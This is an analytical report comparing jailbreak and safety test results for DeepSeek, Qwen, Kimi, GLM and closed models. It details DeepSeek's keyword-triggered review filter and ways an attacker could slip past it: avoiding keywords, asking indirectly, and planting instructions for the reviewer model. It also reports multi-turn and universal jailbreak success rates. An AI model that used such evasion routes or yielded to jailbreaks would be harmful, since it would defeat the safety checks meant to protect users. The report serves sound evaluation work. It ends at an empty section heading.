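The recipe for R1, a single model from January 2025, does not establish how DeepSeek trained V4, or how Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai train Qwen, Kimi and GLM. Safety reward models are common, but developers can differ in how they balance safety and helpfulness, how they treat the reasoning trace and how many steps they use, and they can change these choices between releases.

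### How often developers publish safety results

For most Chinese models, outsiders cannot compare a training method with a published safety result. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

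| SemiAnalysis's finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6 per cent |
| of which available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1 per cent |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9 per cent |

That leaves 13 releases, presumably with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to the particular model.

For open-weight models, the timing is more troubling than the low total. For 22 of the 31, the result came out only after launch. A company can still fix or withdraw a hosted model at that point, but it can't do the same for weights that people have already downloaded.

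The 3.6 per cent figure counts releases, so a minor variant has the same weight as a flagship, and developers often publish a model in many sizes. If the nine companies test their flagships more often than their small models, published results could cover well over 3.6 per cent of actual use. The count also goes back to 2021, before China's rules on generative AI and before most of these companies had a chatbot.

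China Economic Review notes that companies that published no test results could still have tested their models privately. Chinese filing rules make this likely for the models behind public chatbots, and those results should exist in a government file even if the public never sees them.

A count that covers only Chinese companies cannot show that they disclose less than their foreign rivals, and poor safety practice is not specific to China. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers grades AI companies, gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The grades cover more than what companies publish, so they do not directly test SemiAnalysis's finding.

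Outside testing could fill part of the gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a ChinAI newsletter summary of the announcement, CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. Registration is voluntary, so the developers with the weakest refusals have the least reason to take part.

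## DeepSeek's own tests of R1, with and without its service filters

DeepSeek did publish safety results for R1, in a supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*. It tested the model both alone and behind its app's service filter, and the scores differed greatly. Only the scores for the model alone apply to downloaded copies of the model.

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 and collected some of the benchmark scores in April. It later added details on safety in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news report from September 2025.

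### How the filter works

The filter checks each round of a conversation in four steps:

1. Software compares the user's message with a list of keywords that are common in ethical and safety subjects.
2. If a keyword matches, the system flags the dialogue, puts the message and R1's answer into a fixed review prompt and sends it to V3.
3. V3 analyses the answer against eleven written standards and returns the number of each standard it violates, or −1 if it violates none.
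4. The system uses V3's result to decide whether to retract the dialogue.

DeepSeek chose V3 as a compromise between effectiveness and efficiency. The keyword step also saves compute, because V3 processes only flagged dialogues. But that step checks only the user's message, not the answer, so a harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches V3.

The first of the eleven standards requires V3 to watch for jailbreaks such as role play and leading questions, and to fail an unsafe answer even if it carries a disclaimer. Others cover discrimination, invented private data, advice on illegal activity, and bad medical or legal advice. A few have little to do with harm, such as the ban on promising to send an email that the assistant cannot send.

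No standard names a political subject, but the second requires answers to comply with local policies, laws and regulations, which for a service in mainland China would include the content rules. The eighth forbids teaching people to get around network restrictions, which is an ordinary privacy question in many other countries.

In its tests, DeepSeek counts a harmful answer as a refusal if the system retracts it, even though the user may already have read or copied part of it.

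### The public benchmarks

DeepSeek reports scores on six public benchmarks, where 100 is the safest possible result. It compares R1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests | plain requests about abuse, self-harm, scams and illegal items | 97.5 | 98.5–100 |
| BBQ | social bias in answers to questions | 96.6 | 92.1–97.3 |
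| Anthropic Red Team | people's attempts to provoke harmful answers | 96.2 | 98.3–99.7 |
| XSTest | harmful requests, and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse | 95.3 | 96.4–97.9 |
| Do-Not-Answer | requests in 61 risk types | 94.8 | 86.2–95.9 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, including copyright | 89.3 with filter, 35.0 without | 72.7–84.0 |

Nearly every model scores above 90 on the first five benchmarks, so those scores show little difference between models. DeepSeek took the scores for four of the benchmarks from HELM, an independent evaluation platform at Stanford, and ran Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench itself.

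HarmBench is the only benchmark on which DeepSeek reports a separate score for R1 without the filter, 35.0 against 89.3 with it. DeepSeek also gives an average without the filter, 85.9 against 95.0 with it, but that average uses the lower HarmBench score and leaves the other five scores unchanged, so it adds no new measurement of the model without the filter.

DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on HarmBench to intellectual property requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", which R1 did not refuse. Such requests can explain only part of the weakness. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes the text part of HarmBench as 200 standard requests, 100 that come with a passage of context and 100 about copyright. If DeepSeek used all 400, R1 without the service filters failed 260 of them. At most 100 of those failures concerned copyright, so R1 must have failed at least 160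 of the other 300 requests, or 53 per cent. If DeepSeek left out the requests with context, R1 must still have failed at least 95 of the 200 standard ones.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika et al., 2024) also provides some evidence that copyright requests are not especially easy to get past a model. Attacks on open models succeeded much less often on copyright than on other subjects. The study used different models and a different judge, so R1 may be an exception. Part of the shortfall comes from the reasoning trace, since R1's score without the filter rises from 35.0 to 58.0 when the trace is hidden.

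HarmBench scores from different testers are hard to compare. DeepSeek found the original judge, a classifier built on the small model Llama 2 13B, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. According to Stanford AIMS's catalogue entry *HarmBench*, HELM uses its own classifier and sends each request directly, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. DeepSeek says it followed the official method but doesn't say whether it used those attacks.

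### 1,120 questions of DeepSeek's own

DeepSeek's in-house test covers 28 subcategories of risk. For each one, staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. GPT-4o judged each answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal, and an answer had to point out the risk to count as safe. DeepSeek prefers such answers to refusals because they can warn the user, so its scoring is fairer to careful answers than the must-refuse test in the Chinese standard.

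The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), names all 28 subcategories. Eight concern discrimination, eleven concern illegal behaviour, five concern harm to people, and four concern ethics in the family, marriage, education and work. Only one, threats to national security, is plainly political, so the results provide almost no evidence about political refusals.

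R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the questions, and the filter reduced this to 8.5 per cent.

| Group | Questions | Unsafe, R1 alone | Unsafe, with filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 320 | 19.7% | 9.1% | 54% |
| Illegal behaviour | 440 | 28.9% | 6.6% | 77% |
| Harm to people | 200 | 32.5% | 13.0% | 60% |
| Ethics | 160 | 16.9% | 6.9% | 59% |
| All | 1,120 | 25.2% | 8.5% | 66% |

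DeepSeek's conclusion that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour is true only of the service with its filter. Without the filter, illegal behaviour is R1's second-worst group, and a user of the downloaded model would get an unsafe answer to more than a quarter of those questions.

The filter works best on illegal behaviour and worst on discrimination, as one would expect from a system that starts with keywords. Questions about drugs or hacking tend to contain telltale words, while a prejudiced question about a neighbour may not. V3 may also judge crime better than prejudice, but DeepSeek doesn't report how many unsafe answers got past each step.

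The filter also blocked some acceptable answers. With it, R1's safe answers fell from 69.2 to 64.2 per cent of the total, a difference of about 56 questions. All 1,120 questions touch on a risk, so the test can't measure how often the filter retracts answers to ordinary requests, such as a nurse's question about drug overdoses. XSTest does include harmless requests, but DeepSeek gives no separate XSTest scores with and without the filter.

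### Under jailbreaks

To test resistance to attack, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and randomly combined them with the in-house questions. It published only overall rates for this test, with no breakdown by template or subject. The table below counts a response as a safe answer if it was neither unsafe nor a refusal.

| | Plain: unsafe | Plain: refused | Plain: safe | Jailbreak: unsafe | Jailbreak: refused | Jailbreak: safe |
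|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 5.6 | 69.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 64.2 | 4.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| V3 alone | 17.6 | 8.1 | 74.3 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 69.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 80.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 60.9 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 85.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 51.9 |
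| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 12.1 | 79.8 | 8.1 |

(All figures are percentages of answers.)

R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, more than twice V3's rate and nearly three times Qwen's. The filter cut the rate to 4.3 per cent by replacing harmful answers with refusals, which rose from 1.9 to 87.3 per cent. Safe answers fell from 12.2 to 8.4 per cent. The filter can block R1's answers but not rewrite them, so it could not add safe ones.

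The filter had far less to block from V3. Under jailbreaks, more than half of V3's answers were safe without the filter, and most of those passed it. A developer who wants useful answers to awkward questions therefore gets much more from a model like V3 than from R1 when both run behind a filter, even though both then have low unsafe rates.

R1 and V3 share the pretrained V3-Base, so the difference between them must come from later training. DeepSeek doesn't isolate the cause. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3.

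With the filter on, 4.3 per cent of R1's answers to jailbreaks were unsafe, compared with 8.5 per cent of its answers to plain questions. The filter removed about 95 per cent of the unsafe answers to jailbreaks but only 66 per cent of those to plain questions. The most likely reason is that the jailbreak templates contain words on the keyword list, so more dialogues reach V3. V3's review prompt also includes an instruction to check for manipulation, which is easier to spot in a jailbreak than in a polite question with a harmful answer.

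If that is right, the 4.3 per cent figure depends on the attacker using recognisable templates. Someone who knew how the filter worked could avoid the obvious words or ask indirectly. The review prompt also includes the user's message, so an attacker could try to write instructions for V3 into it. DeepSeek reports no test of either method. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher who published a critique of the R1 study calls its safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the attacks are fixed in advance, whereas real attackers change theirs when one fails.

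Under jailbreaks, R1 alone refused less often, and with the filter, both DeepSeek models gave fewer unsafe answers. These results don't quite match DeepSeek's summary of the test, which states that all models gave more unsafe answers and more refusals under jailbreaks.

DeepSeek also changed its instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, for the jailbreak test to make it more alert to manipulation, so some of the increase in unsafe answers may come from stricter judging. Stricter judging probably explains little of R1's 60.7-point rise, since the same change applied to the other models and none of them rose by more than 19 points.

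### Fifty languages

DeepSeek translated the in-house questions into 50 other languages to see whether R1's safety carries over from Chinese and English. It translated the full set into the common languages and a sample into the rest, which gave 9,330 questions. A safe answer scored 5 points, a refusal 4 and an unsafe answer 0.

| | Score, as a percentage of all possible points |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 |
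| V3 with filter | 86.5 |
| R1 with filter | 85.9 |
| V3 alone | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 |
| R1 alone | 74.2 |

Under this scoring, a program that refused every question would get 80, more than R1, V3 or GPT-4o scored without DeepSeek's filter. The filter raised R1's score by 11.7 points, and most of that gain probably comes from the credit given to refusals, because the filter can refuse a question but can't write a safe answer.

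Applying the same formula to the Chinese and English results gives R1 alone a score of 69.2 + 0.8 × 5.6, or about 73.7. It scored 74.2 in the other languages, so on plain questions it seems about as safe in those languages as in Chinese and English. Its lowest score was 66.8, in Vietnamese, and it scored 70.1 in Swahili. The judge, GPT-4o, may be less reliable in languages it is weaker in, and the samples for some languages must be small, since the average is only 187 questions per language.

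DeepSeek calls a language high-risk for a model if the model scores below 60 in it, and it found no high-risk languages for R1. The threshold is low, since a model that never refused could give unsafe answers to 39 per cent of questions and still pass.

The filter helped least in Khmer, where it raised R1's score by 6.1 points, and in Urdu, where it added 6.6 points to an already high 84.1. The small gain in Khmer could be because the filter's keyword list has few Khmer words, although DeepSeek doesn't say which languages the list covers. DeepSeek also published no results for the jailbreak templates in these 50 languages.

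### Is R1 alone "moderately" safe?

DeepSeek concludes that R1 is moderately safe without the filter, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that the filter raises its safety to a "superior" standard.

On plain questions, R1 is about as safe as GPT-4o. Its unsafe rate on DeepSeek's in-house questions is 25.2 per cent, 3.2 points above GPT-4o's, which is within the usual margin of error for two tests of this size. In the 50-language test, the two are a point apart. But GPT-4o had the highest unsafe rate of the four rivals on the in-house questions, where DeepSeek describes both models as "relatively unsafe".

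R1 did much worse than GPT-4o on jailbreak prompts, giving unsafe answers to 85.9 per cent of them, compared with 30.4 per cent for GPT-4o. It also did worse on HarmBench, scoring 35.0 to GPT-4o's 72.7. A model is not moderately safe if a mildly curious user can get unsafe answers from it with a ready-made template. The overall verdict leaves out the test in which R1 did worst.

DeepSeek compared R1 without its filter to other companies' models, whose scores include whatever filters those companies use. DeepSeek could not switch those filters off, and it suspects that o1's many refusals come from strict filtering. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an outside test, found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, but suggests that OpenAI's check for policy violations may explain much of the difference. The gap between R1 and o1 under jailbreaks therefore doesn't show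 how much safer o1's weights are. The comparison with V3 is fairer because DeepSeek tested both models with the filter off. The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B may be too, since DeepSeek says that locally run models such as Qwen's lack a filter, but it does not state how it ran this one.

DeepSeek wrote the questions, the templates and the filter, and GPT-4o judged the responses. DeepSeek compared a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on the plain questions with human verdicts and found more than 95 per cent agreement. That is accurate enough to establish a difference like 85.9 against 36.4 per cent, but not to rank R1 with the filter (4.3 per cent) against V3 with the filter (2.3 per cent), because the judge's errors could be as large as the rates themselves.

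The 85.9 per cent figure is more trustworthy than the 4.3 per cent figure because a company has little reason to exaggerate how vulnerable its own model is. The lower figure depends on a filter whose designers may have developed it using the same attack templates as the test, so only an outside tester with new attacks could confirm it.

### Advice to deployers

DeepSeek recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 add a similar filter and adapt the safety standards in the review prompt to their own needs. The supplement contains the whole review prompt, and V3, the reviewer, is an open-weight model. The keyword list is missing, so a deployer has to write one or send every dialogue for review, which would cost more but would cover the dialogues that keyword matching misses.

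This advice suits a company whose customers might misuse its product. It doesn't stop someone who runs R1 at home to get harmful answers, because that person would leave the filter out. DeepSeek acknowledges that open models face more severe jailbreak problems because locally run copies have no risk control system.

DeepSeek has not made such a detailed safety section a regular part of its reports. The contents list of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the April 2026 preview, includes Chinese writing, search, office work and coding but no section on safety.

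## Jailbreak tests by security companies and academics

Outside testers began publishing results for R1 within days of its release. The best known came from Cisco, which tested R1 with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and reported that its attack worked on every prompt. Most later tests are larger and cover newer models. Scores for Qwen, Kimi and GLM in these tests range from excellent to very poor, depending on the model and the attack.

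### Fifty prompts against R1

The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests and ran an automated jailbreaking program on each. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0 so that others could reproduce the answers. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. A prompt counted as a success if the program found any jailbreak for it. The assessment cost less than $50.

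Cisco published the results on 31 January 2025, a date inferred from Dyos (2025), *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. The press reported the scores of R1's rivals.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% |

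TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives the figure for Llama, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the one for Claude. The team also tested GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored somewhere between 36 and 96 per cent, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

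The model at 96 per cent is American and, like R1, open-weight, so being so easy to jailbreak was not unique to Chinese models.

All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, but its true attack success rate on such prompts could be a little below 100 per cent. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is about 94 per cent, since 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Llama resisted two of 50 prompts, which is too few to separate it from R1. If the two models were equally weak and two of the 100 attempts failed at random, both failures would be Llama's about one time in four. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be chance, since the 95 per cent interval for o1 runs from 16 to 40 per cent.

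The sample gives little information about severity, since every success counts the same and about twelve of 50 random HarmBench prompts would concern copyright. Cisco reported no scores for the same prompts without the attack, so its results don't show how often R1 refused plain requests. As in DeepSeek's own tests, a filter may account for much of o1's result, since Cisco credits o1's "model guardrails" with blocking most attacks.

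Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Cisco's test cannot support that, because it included no version of R1 trained differently, and Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did nearly as badly. Cisco also sells the kind of protection it recommended to R1's users.

The 100 per cent figure is now history, though it still matters to anyone who runs a copy of the January 2025 weights.

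### The "R1" in the o3-mini comparison

*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, by Aitor Arrieta and four colleagues from two Spanish universities, found ten times as many unsafe answers from R1 as from o3-mini without using a jailbreaking program. A tool called ASTRAL wrote 1,260 prompts, three for every combination of 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. GPT-3.5 judged the answers, and the researchers then read all those it had marked unsafe or unclear. They did not read the answers it had passed, so the unsafe totals for both models may be too low.

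| | "R1" (70B) | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Judge marked unsafe | 161 | 20 |
| of which people confirmed | 148 | 13 |
| Judge unsure, people found unsafe | 3 | 2 |
| Confirmed unsafe, total | 151 (12.0%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| Prompts that OpenAI's filter stopped | – | 565 (44.8%) |

The model in the first column is the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, a distilled model that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. The full R1 was too large for the team's hardware. The tenfold gap is therefore not direct evidence about the model that Cisco tested.

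OpenAI's filter stopped nearly half the prompts before they reached o3-mini. Of the 695 that got through, 15 (2.2 per cent) led to unsafe answers. That is still well below 12 per cent, but the filter presumably stopped the worst prompts, so the 695 were probably easier to answer safely than the full set.

Arrieta and colleagues had already put the same prompts to older OpenAI models, before OpenAI added this filter. The judge marked 79 of GPT-4o's answers and 59 of GPT-4's as unsafe. The comparable figure for the DeepSeek model is 161, about twice GPT-4o's, and GPT-3.5 did worse than all three. The twofold difference is a better estimate of the gap between the models than the tenfold one, which largely comes from comparing a model with a service.

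The team also judged the DeepSeek model's unsafe answers to be more detailed and easier to recognise than o3-mini's. They admit that such judgements vary with culture, citing civilian gun use, which many Europeans view with more suspicion than people elsewhere do.

### Chinese prompts and English prompts

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, the Chinese team of Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built 3,100 test cases, in both Chinese and English, from the official list of 31 risks in TC260-003. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The team left out the results for sensitive services, which only experts could have judged.

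Their main finding is that DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers more often in English, by an average of 21.7 points across two very different models.

| Unsafe answers, mean of four risk groups | Chinese | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 9.3% | 12.9% | 3.6 points |
| R1 | 22.5% | 62.2% | 39.8 points |

Nearly all of the gap between English and Chinese comes from R1. On commercial violations, V3 was even slightly safer in English than in Chinese. Ying and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the prompts were plain requests with no jailbreak, so the figures are rates of unsafe responses.

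Politics explains little of the gap, although an English answer about Taiwan that most foreigners would find harmless can break the Chinese standard. R1's unsafe rate rose by 44.7 points from Chinese to English in the group on socialist values, and by 46.4 points in the largely non-political group on other people's rights. A filter with a mainly Chinese keyword list could also make a service look safer in Chinese, but then V3 should show a similar gap if the testers reached both models in the same way. The most likely cause is that R1's refusal training carried over poorly to English, although the study did not test this.

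Jailbreaks almost closed the gap between Chinese and English. Ying and colleagues added known attacks to their prompts and had people judge all of the answers from R1 and V3. Across the ten risk types they chart, the attacks on R1 succeeded on average 87 per cent of the time in Chinese and 91 per cent in English. V3 did even worse than R1, the reverse of the order in DeepSeek's own tests.

### Qwen: better than R1, with exceptions

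Ying and colleagues also tested models from other Chinese developers, including two from Alibaba, the hosted Qwen-Max and the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B. The scores below are for Chinese prompts, and the jailbreak column averages scores across the same ten risk types.

| Unsafe answers | Plain prompts | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 3.6% | 53% |
| Moonshot-v1-8k | 6.3% | 52% |
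| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B | 26.6% | 91% |

Safety scores varied widely between Qwen models in early 2025. Qwen-Max was much safer than R1 with and without jailbreaks, though its scores may reflect Alibaba's service filter. QwQ, which anyone could download, was slightly less safe than R1.

Newer open-weight Qwen models have done far better. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models, using several judges, including language models and moderation tools. Their jailbreak score combines three published sets of attacks. They ran the open-weight models on their own machines, so Qwen3.5's scores should reflect its weights alone, though they list R1 among the systems they reached through an API. In the table, 100 is the best score, and a high over-refusal score means a model refuses few harmless requests.

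| | Jailbreak robustness | Safety without attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.8 | 97.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 97.5 | 94.4 |

Qwen3.5 resisted these attacks about as well as Claude 4.5 and nearly twice as well as R1. Its versions with 9 to 122 billion parameters all scored above 98, so size can't explain the resistance, and training probably does. But R1 did better than Qwen3.5 on harmful requests without an attack and on harmless requests. This would fit a model that has learned to recognise what a jailbreak looks like more than the harm in a request. The attacks were also public long before Alibaba trained Qwen3.5, so the company may have trained on similar ones. Deniz and colleagues found that a model's resistance to one style of jailbreak was almost no guarantee of resistance to another.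 On average, a model's scores on its best and worst jailbreak categories were 47 points apart.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested the smaller Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. The model's share of safe answers fell from 99.0 per cent without an attack to 75.6 per cent with one, and to 52.0 per cent under attack with its reasoning mode on. The share for DeepSeek-7B-Chat, a much older model, fell from 54.8 to 21.7 per cent. The effect of reasoning depends on the attack. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) found that QwQ was 42.3 percentage points more vulnerable than its non-reasoning counterpart to one type of attack, but 26.9 points less vulnerable when the attacker wanted malware.

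Qwen's advantage over DeepSeek shrinks or disappears in tests that go beyond a single text message. *DREAM* (2025) tested attacks on models working as agents, which carry out tasks with tools over many steps. The average attack success rate was 74.2 per cent for Qwen3-235B and 72.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. For attacks meant to produce vulnerable code, Qwen's rate was 97.6 per cent and DeepSeek's was 83.3 per cent.

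Images were another weak point. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) compared four models, adjusting statistically for differences between participants and between prompts. When prompts combined text with an image, the odds of a successful attack on Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus were about 34 times those for GPT-4o. For text-only prompts, the same figures imply that Qwen's odds were only about 15 per cent higher. Pixtral 12B, from the French company Mistral, was more vulnerable than Qwen to both kinds of prompt.

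For *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco researchers used automated software to attack eight open-weight models, including Qwen 3. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded between 25.86 and 92.78 per cent of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. The researchers describe Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 as capability-focused and argue that such priorities affect a model's resistance to attack.

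### Kimi and GLM

Moonshot's models seem to have improved quickly against known attacks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models on plain harmful requests and then with jailbreaks.

| Unsafe answers | No attack | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.00% | 2.40% |

K2.5's rate of unsafe answers under attack was about a twenty-fifth of K2's. GLM-4.7's rate was slightly lower under attack than without one, but the difference is well within sampling error. The percentages are consistent with 300 plain prompts and 1,500 attacked ones for each model, in which case GLM-4.7 gave 9 unsafe answers to the plain prompts and 36 to the attacked ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2, did much worse under jailbreaks, at 45.33 per cent.

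In July 2026 F5, an American security company, published an index of models' resistance to common jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Higher scores mean greater resistance. GLM-5.2, a newer GLM model, scored 46.58, against 81.13 for Qwen3.5-397B and 93.08 for the leader, Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 scored about as well as DeepSeek's more robust models, and most other Qwen models were in the 60s and 70s. F5 concludes that neither the provider nor the model family reliably predicts a model's resistance. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports another evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was far behind the best closed models on safety, while CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, rated its safeguards as mixed.

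Kimi looks close to the frontier on public benchmarks. Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 a jailbreak score of 100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5. Ubicloud warns readers not to rely on such results alone, and later work by FAR.AI, an American AI safety organisation, supports that warning. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4 per cent under attack.

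### Why tests of the same model disagree

In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, first unchanged and then with eleven known attacks, each in a single message. The overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent under attack. However, V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. The unsafe rate of the three smaller models, among them Qwen2.5-7B, rose by about 21 percentage points on average.

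FAR.AI got nearly the opposite result for V4 Pro in May. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the model refused every direct harmful request, but the paper's attacks succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time.

Both results can be right, because MLCommons averaged over a fixed set of attacks, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. If ten attacks always failed against a model and an eleventh always succeeded, the average attack success rate would be 9 per cent, but anyone who knew the eleventh could still jailbreak the model every time. The average is useful to developers comparing models under ordinary misuse. The success rate of the most effective attack is a better measure of whether refusals can stop a determined person, and V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro both fail on that measure.

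Maple and colleagues suggest that unsafe answers may have fallen under attack because the models recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the altered requests, or because the judge misclassified the answers. The judge was a group of language models calibrated on 859 human-labelled answers, on which it passed 16.4 per cent of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 per cent of safe ones as harmful. If it had wrongly flagged safe answers at that rate across the whole benchmark, the overall unsafe rate could not have been as low as 11 or 19 per cent. It must therefore make fewer such mistakes on most answers, perhaps because many are plain refusals, but its error rate for each model is unknown. A small change in a model's score under attack may be due entirely to judge error.

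In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reported success rate of a jailbreak depends on how the answers are judged. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways. One group of attacks had an average success rate of 96.0 per cent when the judge was a keyword search, but 2.7 per cent when a Qwen3 model judged the answers with instructions from StrongREJECT, a published scoring method that considers how specific and convincing the harmful help is. The keyword search looks for stock phrases of refusal, so it can count an answer as a success even if the answer would be useless to a criminal.

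Cisco's human checks make an error of that size unlikely in its R1 test. Using temperature 0 is a bigger limit on what the test can show about other models. Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, with no attack. The Qwen3 judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. A test that records one answer per request at temperature 0 would miss most of these failures.

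### Closed models under attack

Defenders of the Chinese developers often reply that closed models fail too, which was largely true in early 2025. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found that closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave harmful answers under strong attack. Together with Llama's 96 per cent in the Cisco test, this result makes it hard to present R1's weakness as specific to Chinese models.

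The reply is weaker now, because closed models differ more than they did in how well they resist jailbreaks. Cisco ran a companion test on 15 of them and found success rates between 2.19 and 64.91 per cent for single-message attacks, and between 7.89 and 88.30 per cent for attacks over several messages. The rate rose from 2.19 to 11.16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in longer conversations, and from 2.74 to 24.68 per cent for GPT-5.4. The worst closed models were about as vulnerable as the worst open-weight models in Cisco's earlier test. But the lowest rate among the eight open-weight models over several messages was 25.86 per cent, higher than the rate for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

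FAR.AI found a similar split in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports tests of 1,500 combinations of known techniques on four closed flagship models, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one of these fields. It found many for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and finding one by random search cost an estimated average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but cautions that this does not prove them secure.

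Timm and colleagues recommend closing the remaining gaps with several layers of defence, including separate screens for the request, the reasoning trace and the answer. Like DeepSeek's filter, these screens protect a hosted service but not downloaded weights.

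## Government and commissioned audits, from R1 to DeepSeek V4

Governments and paid auditors have also tested some of these models. They usually describe their methods in more detail than security companies do, but governments have political aims and paid auditors want to keep their clients. The most active government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, it was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

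### CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

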